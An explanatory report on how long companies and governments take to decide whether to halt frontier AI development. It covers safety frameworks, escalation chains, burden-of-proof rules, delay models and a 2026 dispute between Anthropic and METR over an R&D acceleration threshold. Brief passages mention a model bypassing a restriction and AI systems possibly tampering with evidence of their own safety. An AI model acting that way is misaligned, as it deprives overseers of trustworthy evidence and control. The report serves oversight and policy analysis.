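# Deliberation delay in corporate and government decisions to halt frontier AI development

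## The stages between a warning sign and a halt

Deliberation delay is the time between the first available evidence that an AI system may have become dangerous and a binding decision on whether to halt it. The decision can fall to a government or to a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before a bad test result leads to a halt, people have to agree that the result is real, report it to someone with authority, debate what to do and give an order. The model usually keeps running in the meantime.

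### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

Developers look for danger largely through capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon or do a researcher's job unaided. They compare the results with a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which a company's policy or a law calls for some action.

Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, which leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets one threshold at systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, includes a numerical criterion. It can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the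 earlier rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. Even so, the company writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

A policy of this kind, called a safety framework, is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests for, what it does about them and who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three as tying capability thresholds to stronger security and deployment controls. Such controls are a milder response than a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic went further in the first version of its framework, committing to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In the 2026 version,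 Anthropic promises delay only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match one of its highly capable models, but it remains free to pause in others.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some states now require them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a newer proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" on measures such as pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.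 A numerical limit would leave less room to argue about whether a model had crossed it. But pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, and Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### What a halt can stop

A halt can apply to training, internal use or public access, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the others. A company may withdraw a model from customers while its engineers keep using it to build its successor. It may also stop training new models but keep selling the old ones.

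California law also distinguishes deploying a model from using it inside the company. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes the company's own use. But the act also requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Company frameworks can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon's framework 25% on whether it commits the company to pausing development. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a critical threshold without safeguards, but it does not promise to stop developing the model, and it is unclear whether "deploy" includes use inside the company.

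The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes two proposals that would halt very different activities. Under the first, the government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones, and could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Training would stop, but public access would continue in full. The second would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. That restricts one kind of internal use, and the public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI research.

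### From evidence to order

The interval begins when evidence of a trigger appears, even if nobody has noticed it yet. A trigger is an event or measurement that is supposed to start a decision about halting, such as a score above a threshold, a log of a model bypassing a restriction, or a report from an outside tester.

Staff then have to confirm the warning sign. They rerun the test, look for faults in it, and check whether a different set-up would change the score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

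The finding then moves up an escalation chain, the sequence of people and bodies a warning passes through before someone can order a halt. The body at the top deliberates. It may first make a determination, a formal finding that the model has crossed a threshold, and then choose how to respond. How long this takes depends partly on the burden of proof, the rule on which side must make its case, and how strongly, when the evidence is unclear. The body may halt development when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to halt it when there is (a miss). Spending more time on evidence can reduce both errors, but it also prolongs exposure to any real danger.

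The last stage is the order to halt. A binding decision not to halt also ends the deliberation delay, but a meeting that ends without a decision does not. Carrying out the order can involve further delays, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) traces to technical causes such as testing and organisational causes such as approvals.

These stages can be seen in how Anthropic produces its Risk Reports, the periodic documents in which it judges whether the risks of its models are acceptable. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues comment on it and look for gaps, including places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the assessment and on any plans that depend on it. The board ordinarily learns of the decision afterwards,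 so informing it does not add to the delay.

### Where the clock starts

A statement that a company "took ten days" to halt a model means little unless the reader knows when the ten days began. The four natural starting points are when the evidence first exists, when an employee learns of it, when the deciding body hears of it, and when that body makes a formal determination. The table applies all four to an invented case in which the order to halt public access comes on day 45.

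| The clock starts when | Day | Delay until the order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists: a test result lands in a log | 0 | 45 days |
| An employee knows: an engineer reads the log | 12 | 33 days |
| The deciding body hears: a committee receives the file | 35 | 10 days |
| A determination: the committee finds the threshold crossed | 43 | 2 days |

Critics could truthfully say the company took six weeks, counting from the first evidence, and its press office could truthfully say two days, counting from the determination. If the committee instead sent the file back for more tests on day 45, received it again on day 80, made its determination on day 88 and gave the order on day 90, the delay from first evidence would double, while the delay from determination would still be two days.

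Deadlines in laws and frameworks also start at different points. The examples here govern reports and publications, not halts, but the choice of starting point works the same way. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after "determining" that it is using a model internally whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. California's act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act's definitions do not include discovery, so an engineer's first suspicion might count, or only the company's settled view.

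New York changed when its deadline for reporting incidents starts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her memo, which described a report due within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident had occurred. The later text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps that deadline, but the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

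The addition matters because a deadline that starts at determination doesn't limit the time before it. A company could study a warning for a year before making its determination and still meet a 72-hour deadline. Worse, a company that wants more time can delay the determination. The second New York clock narrows this gap because facts can support a reasonable belief well before anyone signs a finding. But lawyers can still dispute when the facts became sufficient, and evidence that nobody has read does not start either clock.

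The gap can be long in practice. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deliberation delay should therefore be measured from the first available evidence. Outsiders often cannot date that evidence and have to measure from a later point, which makes their figure a lower bound.

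### A simple model

Let *c* be the number of days a company needs to confirm the evidence, *e* the days to escalate it and *d* the days to deliberate. If the company goes through each stage once, the delay is *c* + *e* + *d*.

Often it does not go through once. Suppose that at the end of each pass the deciding body sends the file back for more evidence with probability *r*, and that the whole sequence then repeats. Call the expected number of passes *N*. There is always one pass, and with probability *r* the process starts afresh with *N* still to come, so *N* = 1 + *rN*. Solving for *N* gives 1/(1 − *r*), and the expected delay is

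(*c* + *e* + *d*) / (1 − *r*).

In an invented example, confirmation takes 30 days, escalation 5 and deliberation 10, so one pass through the three stages takes 45 days. If the body sends back half of the files it reviews for another full pass (*r* = 0.5), a file needs two passes on average, and the expected delay is 90 days.

Delays vary widely around the average. Half the files in this example finish in 45 days, while one in eight needs at least four passes, which take 180 days or more. The expected delay also rises steeply with *r*, reaching 225 days if the body returns four files in five. Deliberation looks most like delay from outside, but it matters much less here than confirmation. Halving the deliberation time saves 10 days on average, while halving the confirmation time saves 30. Cutting the chance of a return from one half to one quarter also saves 30 days, and a company might do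 this by agreeing in advance what a complete file contains.

A body deciding whether to halt frontier AI development could plausibly send a risk report back for more evidence. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. As an outside reviewer, METR could not send the report back, but a deciding body with the same objections would have had good reason to.

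Calendar days understate the delay when AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year, so the 90 days in the illustration would contain 180 days of progress at the earlier pace. Doubling is a realistic assumption, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a figure close to that for the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, which would put between 117 and 270 days of earlier progress into 90 days. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that by the time people agree that AI can fully automate coding, developers may have passed more dangerous milestones.

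A delay that was tolerable when someone wrote the rule can therefore become too long even if its length doesn't change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a version of this problem in which two countries have both paused AI development. If one secretly resumes, the other must detect it and respond before the cheater catches up, so the detection and implementation delays together must be shorter than the catch-up time. In the model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year of compliance. Detection that takes ten months would be soon enough at the start but too late a year into the pause. Any time the leading country spends deliberating would add to the total delay.

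The formula for deliberation delay leaves out a good deal. For example, it assumes that the stages happen one after another, although a company can run them at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and notes that the steps may overlap and that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. If the committee in the illustration learned of the result on the first day and did its work while the tests were still running, a pass would take as long as its longest stage, 30 days, and the expected delay would fall from 90 days to 60.

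The formula also allows a case to repeat the process indefinitely. A deadline that forces a decision shortens the delay. With at most two passes allowed, the expected delay in the illustration is 67.5 days. But the body then sometimes has to rule on evidence it considers incomplete, and the burden of proof determines whether a false alarm or a miss is the more likely error. An automatic halt, set in advance to take effect when a condition is met, removes the need for a new decision.

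Treating *r* as constant is also a simplification. A second file should be better than the first, which would make another return less likely, but new tests can start new disputes. The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for scheduled dates. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and a case can wait weeks for a committee that meets monthly.

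## Disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

For several months of 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed over whether the company had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR, Anthropic's main outside reviewer, had access to much of the same internal data and agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but still interpreted the evidence differently. Anthropic did not disclose a determination until November 10.

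### What the policy counts as crossing

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. The second, which caused the dispute, is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the rate of progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly due in large part to automation and not to more staff or computing power.

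The earlier rate is a demanding standard. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress the company has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

A footnote in the policy gives the example of a developer that, in an ordinary year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). An 18-fold scaleup in one year would be only about 1.3 times the earlier rate.

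The footnote also notes that doubling researchers' productivity is different. If computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress must run at roughly 2.5 to 3 times its earlier rate. Researchers' labour must speed up even more, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case tripling algorithmic progress requires a ninefold gain in labour.

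Under these assumptions, if researchers work *L* times as fast, algorithmic progress speeds up by √*L*. Computing power grows as before, and in the footnote's example it accounts for half of all progress, so the overall rate rises to (1 + √*L*)/2 times its old level. If researchers work four times as fast, the overall rate rises to only 1.5 times its old level, and doubling it takes a ninefold speed-up. The real requirement is probably higher, since ideas get harder to find as research advances, and Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold. A company can therefore truthfully report both that its staff get several times as much done and that it has not met the threshold.

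### From the February report to the November determination

The dispute began with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff about their use of Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, none of it public.

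In its May review, METR found this case inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. Evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then. By the summer, this had become the main point in dispute.

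Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models as of July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report's publication to August 14, 30 days after the coverage date and the maximum the policy allows. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company reported signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly.

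In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times the earlier rate, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

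By then, METR was working inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

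On October 26, while METR was finishing its work, Anthropic sent regulators its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. This gave a second source of information. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 5 METR published a review of the August report and a longer assessment. In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In the assessment, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The next day Cotra compared the public findings with the policy's wording and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already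 crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted text. Four days later Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it had met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Coverage date of the second Risk Report | 0 |
| August 12 | METR begins work inside Anthropic | 28 |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report: not yet twofold | 30 |
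| October 29 | METR finishes its work there | 106 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and review | 113 |
| November 6 | Cotra reads the threshold as already crossed | 114 |
| November 10 | Anthropic discloses its determination | 118 |

The disclosed determination came 118 days after the models of July 15 and 88 days after the August report was published. METR estimates from the main benchmark index that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so those 118 days were equivalent to about 224 days at the earlier pace.

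Both counts end when Anthropic told investors of its determination, which it may have made some days earlier. They start at dates that outsiders can see, although the data behind the August report must have begun to accumulate before then. Because the determination was not a decision on whether to halt anything, the counts mostly measure the time taken for confirmation.

### Why the measurements did not settle it

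The threshold is 2, and the best estimates fell just below it, with wide uncertainty. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate from that index as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval corresponds to an effective scaleup of between 27-fold and about 470-fold in a year, and the threshold corresponds to 81-fold. METR also tried other reasonable methods of analysis and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

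No plausible amount of extra testing would have distinguished a true value of 1.97 from 2. That would require a measurement error of less than 0.03, and the interval METR reported extends from 0.4 below its estimate to 0.9 above it. The result of applying a rule with a cutoff of 2 therefore depends on the analyst's choices.

One of those choices is the baseline. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the nineteen months before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as a comparison with "a year ago". The policy refers to progress without significant help from AI and specifies neither period. The multiple is too high if the earlier months were unusually slow, as METR acknowledged they might have been, and too low if AI was already helping in those months, because the baseline would then include some of the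 effect it is supposed to exclude.

#### Tests near their ceiling

METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve most of the problems in them.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, a real acceleration can look like a plateau. On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 problems, if a model solves half and its successor halves the error rate, the score rises from 50% to 75%. Halving the error rate of a model that solves 95% raises the score only to 97.5%. That is five more problems, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Adding harder problems restores room for improvement, but someone then has to decide how the new scores correspond to the old ones, and this decision affects the measured rate of progress.

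#### Surveys of staff

Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids the ceiling but introduces other errors. METR criticized the February survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that it had found it hard in earlier research to get calibrated answers to such questions. One of the 16 people had also not responded, and Anthropic counted that as a no. Even if the other 15 had all answered no and were a random sample of the staff, up to 18% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence.

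The wording of a survey question can matter more than the number of people who answer it. METR (2026) ran a larger survey that separated speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, what a team or its leaders would find useful. Speed rises much more than value when people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises simpler doubts about a later Anthropic survey, starting with what respondents were asked and how long they spent on their answers.

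Taken at face value, the reported figures fall on both sides of the threshold. Under Cotra's assumptions, a fourfold gain in labour corresponds to progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate. Anthropic staff have since informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which corresponds to 2.2 times the earlier rate. Some of that rise reflects better models, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

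Estimates based on records of output also depend on assumptions, though they look more objective. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling labour gives a rate of only 1.2 in the conversion above, so his lower bound is compatible with Anthropic's August position.

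#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Under the policy, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the first burst of acceleration in late 2025.

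Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, AI alone would make the pace 1.7 times as fast. The result depends on how the speed-up is divided among its causes. Taking 80% of the extra 100% gives 1.8, while treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74.

The policy requires the total rate to double, but it need only be *plausible* that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation. If AI had to produce the whole doubling, either number would leave Anthropic short. But an 80% share seems to meet the policy's standard comfortably, which is part of the reason Cotra thought the question settled. The attribution dispute therefore weakens the case for a crossing less than it first appears to, as long as the total rate really did double.

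#### One model or a trend

One strong model can steepen a trend measured over a short period, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed for good. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and a new model scores 10 points above the trend line, the measured rate of progress is twice the usual rate over one year, 1.5 times over two years, and 1.25 times over four. Results from later models are needed to tell whether the faster pace will last.

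Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, the company's most powerful public model in August, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Once he adds the newest internal models, the data no longer fit that pattern, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

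The two sides of a dispute can also be answering different questions. The February report assessed whether a particular model could do researchers' work. The "dramatic acceleration" test concerns a company's overall pace, and a company could meet it without having any single model that is dangerous by itself. METR was therefore consistent when it called the July 15 models low-risk and said in the same sentence that they might have crossed the threshold.

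#### Evidence the public could not see

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the gaps from METR's table, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reasons for the 80% figure are also missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

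The published index scores are thus a minor part of the case, and readers who want to go further must decide how far to trust METR. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. In its favour, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and described what was missing.

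Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers models that it has *concluded* are over the threshold and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. This review is optional while the conclusion is still in doubt, which is when outside scrutiny is most useful. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, could have asked for a review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider assessment.

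#### What people expected beforehand

How much evidence people needed depended on what they had expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Someone with that forecast would at first think that an estimate of 1.9 from saturated benchmarks was probably a measurement error. The same estimate did not surprise Mowshowitz, who had long expected acceleration.

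### Anthropic's grounds

Anthropic had a reasonable case for its August position. Its central estimate was below the threshold, and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company did publish evidence that capabilities were growing faster than linearly, and explained that this fell short of its definition of doubling. Full automation was not close either. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life".

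The evidence was also ambiguous to people who had seen all of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An honest team could have concluded from an estimate just below 2 either that the threshold had not yet been reached or that it roughly had.

The weaker part of Anthropic's position is its public denial, which did not mention that Anthropic privately thought a factor above 2 was plausible. If Anthropic had published its estimate with the range, the August report would have been much closer to METR's conclusion in November.

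When Anthropic made its determination, it said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy permits this because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. Relying on expectations also avoided the measurement problem, since a company that expects its next models to exceed 2 by a good margin does not have to establish whether the present figure is 1.9 or 2.1. If progress is speeding up, a company that waits for measured proof will always make its finding late.

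But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to date than a test score. If expecting a doubling is enough, Anthropic arguably met the threshold on the day its responsible staff first expected one, which could have been in November, in August or earlier. The company's forecasts would help to establish the date, but METR could not describe them. Anthropic's explanation also leaves the August dispute formally open, because the company never ruled on whether the July models had crossed the threshold. METR called it "plausible" that they had, and Cotra's firmer reading concerned the pace over the whole year to October.

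### What the determination set in motion

Anthropic's determination did not stop any training, internal use or public access, and the policy did not require it to. Crossing the threshold by itself triggers protective measures, but Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic plans unconventional research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from the principles it has published for its models. It wants its internal testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined. It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal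 workings.

The policy recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone. A developer past this threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover malicious employees with the highest level of access and the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence of their own safety.

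The most definite consequence is external review. On Anthropic's usual schedule, the Risk Report after August is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. If it covers models over the threshold and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly unredacted version within a week of the board and the trust receiving theirs. Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days, so they could come as late as March. The duty may not apply even then, because it depends on a *model* having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its determination on models it had yet to build.

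## Who must prove what before development stops

When evidence is very ambiguous, whether a company has to stop depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's models kept running throughout the dispute over its research threshold. If the company had been required to stop until it could show it was below the threshold, the same evidence would have halted them for months.

### Two default rules

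A proof-of-danger rule lets development continue until someone shows that a system is dangerous, while a proof-of-safety rule stops development until the developer shows that the system is safe. The choice of rule affects who gains from delay.

If development stops only once a model is proven dangerous, the developer benefits from delay. It can train, use and sell the model until the question is settled, and it can put that off without lying by asking for one more test. It also holds most of the evidence, so critics have to argue from whatever data it releases.

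When a developer must prove that its system is safe, it loses sales and its lead over rivals during any delay. This gives it a reason to test quickly and share the results, though it still has a reason to hide bad ones. Its rivals gain from a long argument, as does anyone who opposes the technology altogether. Reviewers may stall too, since people are more likely to blame them for approving a dangerous system than for spending an extra month on a safe one.

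Legislation can also set the burden: the AI Kill Switch Act specifies what officials must find before they order a halt.

### The cost-ratio rule

How strong the evidence should be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss from a miss. Halting is a mistake if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Continuing is a mistake if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pL*. Halting is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

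*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false alarm causes a loss of *C* = 1 and a miss causes a loss of *L* = 99, the body should halt at any probability above 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is 1.98 from continuing and 0.98 from halting. At 0.5%, the figures are about 0.5 and 1, so development should continue. If the two errors were equally bad, the body should halt only above 50%.

The rule can require either proof of danger or proof of safety, depending on how probable the body initially thinks danger is, even when the consequences of a wrong decision are the same. If the body starts at 0.1%, it should let development continue until it sees evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, which would raise the probability to 1%. If it starts at 2%, it should halt development at once, and the developer then needs evidence about twice as likely to appear if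 the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

People disagree about *C* and *L* at least as much as about *p*. *C* depends on how long a halt lasts and how much it stops. *L* can be so large that the rule becomes hard to use. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the body should halt even when *p* is only one in a million, and no existing test could show that a frontier model is safer than that. The rule also treats the decision as a choice between halting and continuing today, although the body can often wait for more evidence.

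### A model of waiting for evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. To apply it to an AI system, a tester calculates the likelihood ratio after each new observation, which is how many times more likely all the evidence so far would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. The tester halts the system if the ratio rises above an upper limit, clears it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing.

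The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. If *α* is the chance of halting a safe system and *β* the chance of clearing a dangerous one, the upper limit is (1 − *β*)/*α* and the lower limit is *β*/(1 − *α*). With both error rates at 5%, the tester halts the system when the evidence is 19 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, and clears it when the reverse is true.

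It is convenient to measure evidence in nats, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because the nats from independent observations add up. One nat is evidence that is *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Half a nat corresponds to a factor of 1.65, and a factor of 19 to 2.94 nats. If evidence arrives at an average of *I* nats a week, the expected number of weeks to a decision when the danger is real is

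[(1 − *β*) ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) + *β* ln(*β*/(1 − *α*))] / *I*.

The table uses a rate of half a nat of information a week. When the danger is real, the decision is to halt unless the tester misses it.

| False alarms accepted | Misses accepted | Weeks to decide if dangerous | Weeks to decide if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 1% | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 20% | 6.4 | 3.1 |

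Reducing both error rates from 5% to 1% adds almost four weeks. A tester who allows only 1% misses but 20% false alarms will usually halt a dangerous system in about a third of the time it takes when both rates are 1%. But developers of safe systems then wait 6.4 weeks on average for a decision, and one in five has to halt unnecessarily.

The test does not specify whether the system runs while testing is under way. With both error rates at 1%, a rule requiring proof of danger lets a dangerous system run for nine weeks on average, and a rule requiring proof of safety keeps a harmless one shut down for the same average time.

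The model assumes that the tester can describe exactly what evidence a dangerous system and a safe one would each produce. It also assumes that observations are independent, that they arrive at a steady average rate whichever hypothesis is true, and that the ratio does not jump far past a limit. Frontier AI fits these assumptions badly. Twenty runs of one flawed benchmark share its flaw, so they provide much less evidence than twenty separate tests, and a saturated benchmark adds almost nothing. The developer may choose which results the tester sees. It may also have a stronger AI model by the ninth week, in which case part of the evidence is about a system it no longer uses.

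### How developers have classified uncertain models

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its framework to require "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. It had previously relied on tests specified in advance, which Anthropic said in its list of changes could miss new risks or be too conservative.

Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against sophisticated attackers without state backing. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. But Opus 4 performed clearly better on the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the need.

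The company released Opus 4 anyway, with filters that check requests and answers for help with making weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. It reserved the right to relax the protections if more testing showed the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI has followed a similar practice. Its framework has two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biological and chemical risk, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same explanation for the company's next major model. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,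 praised the ChatGPT agent decision as a precaution that other developers could copy. By December 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI was evaluating every new model as though it could reach High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's testing methods make such a practice almost necessary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A high score on one of these evaluations therefore leaves the question open until slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, resolves it. If extra safeguards required proof of danger, the model would go without them during that work.

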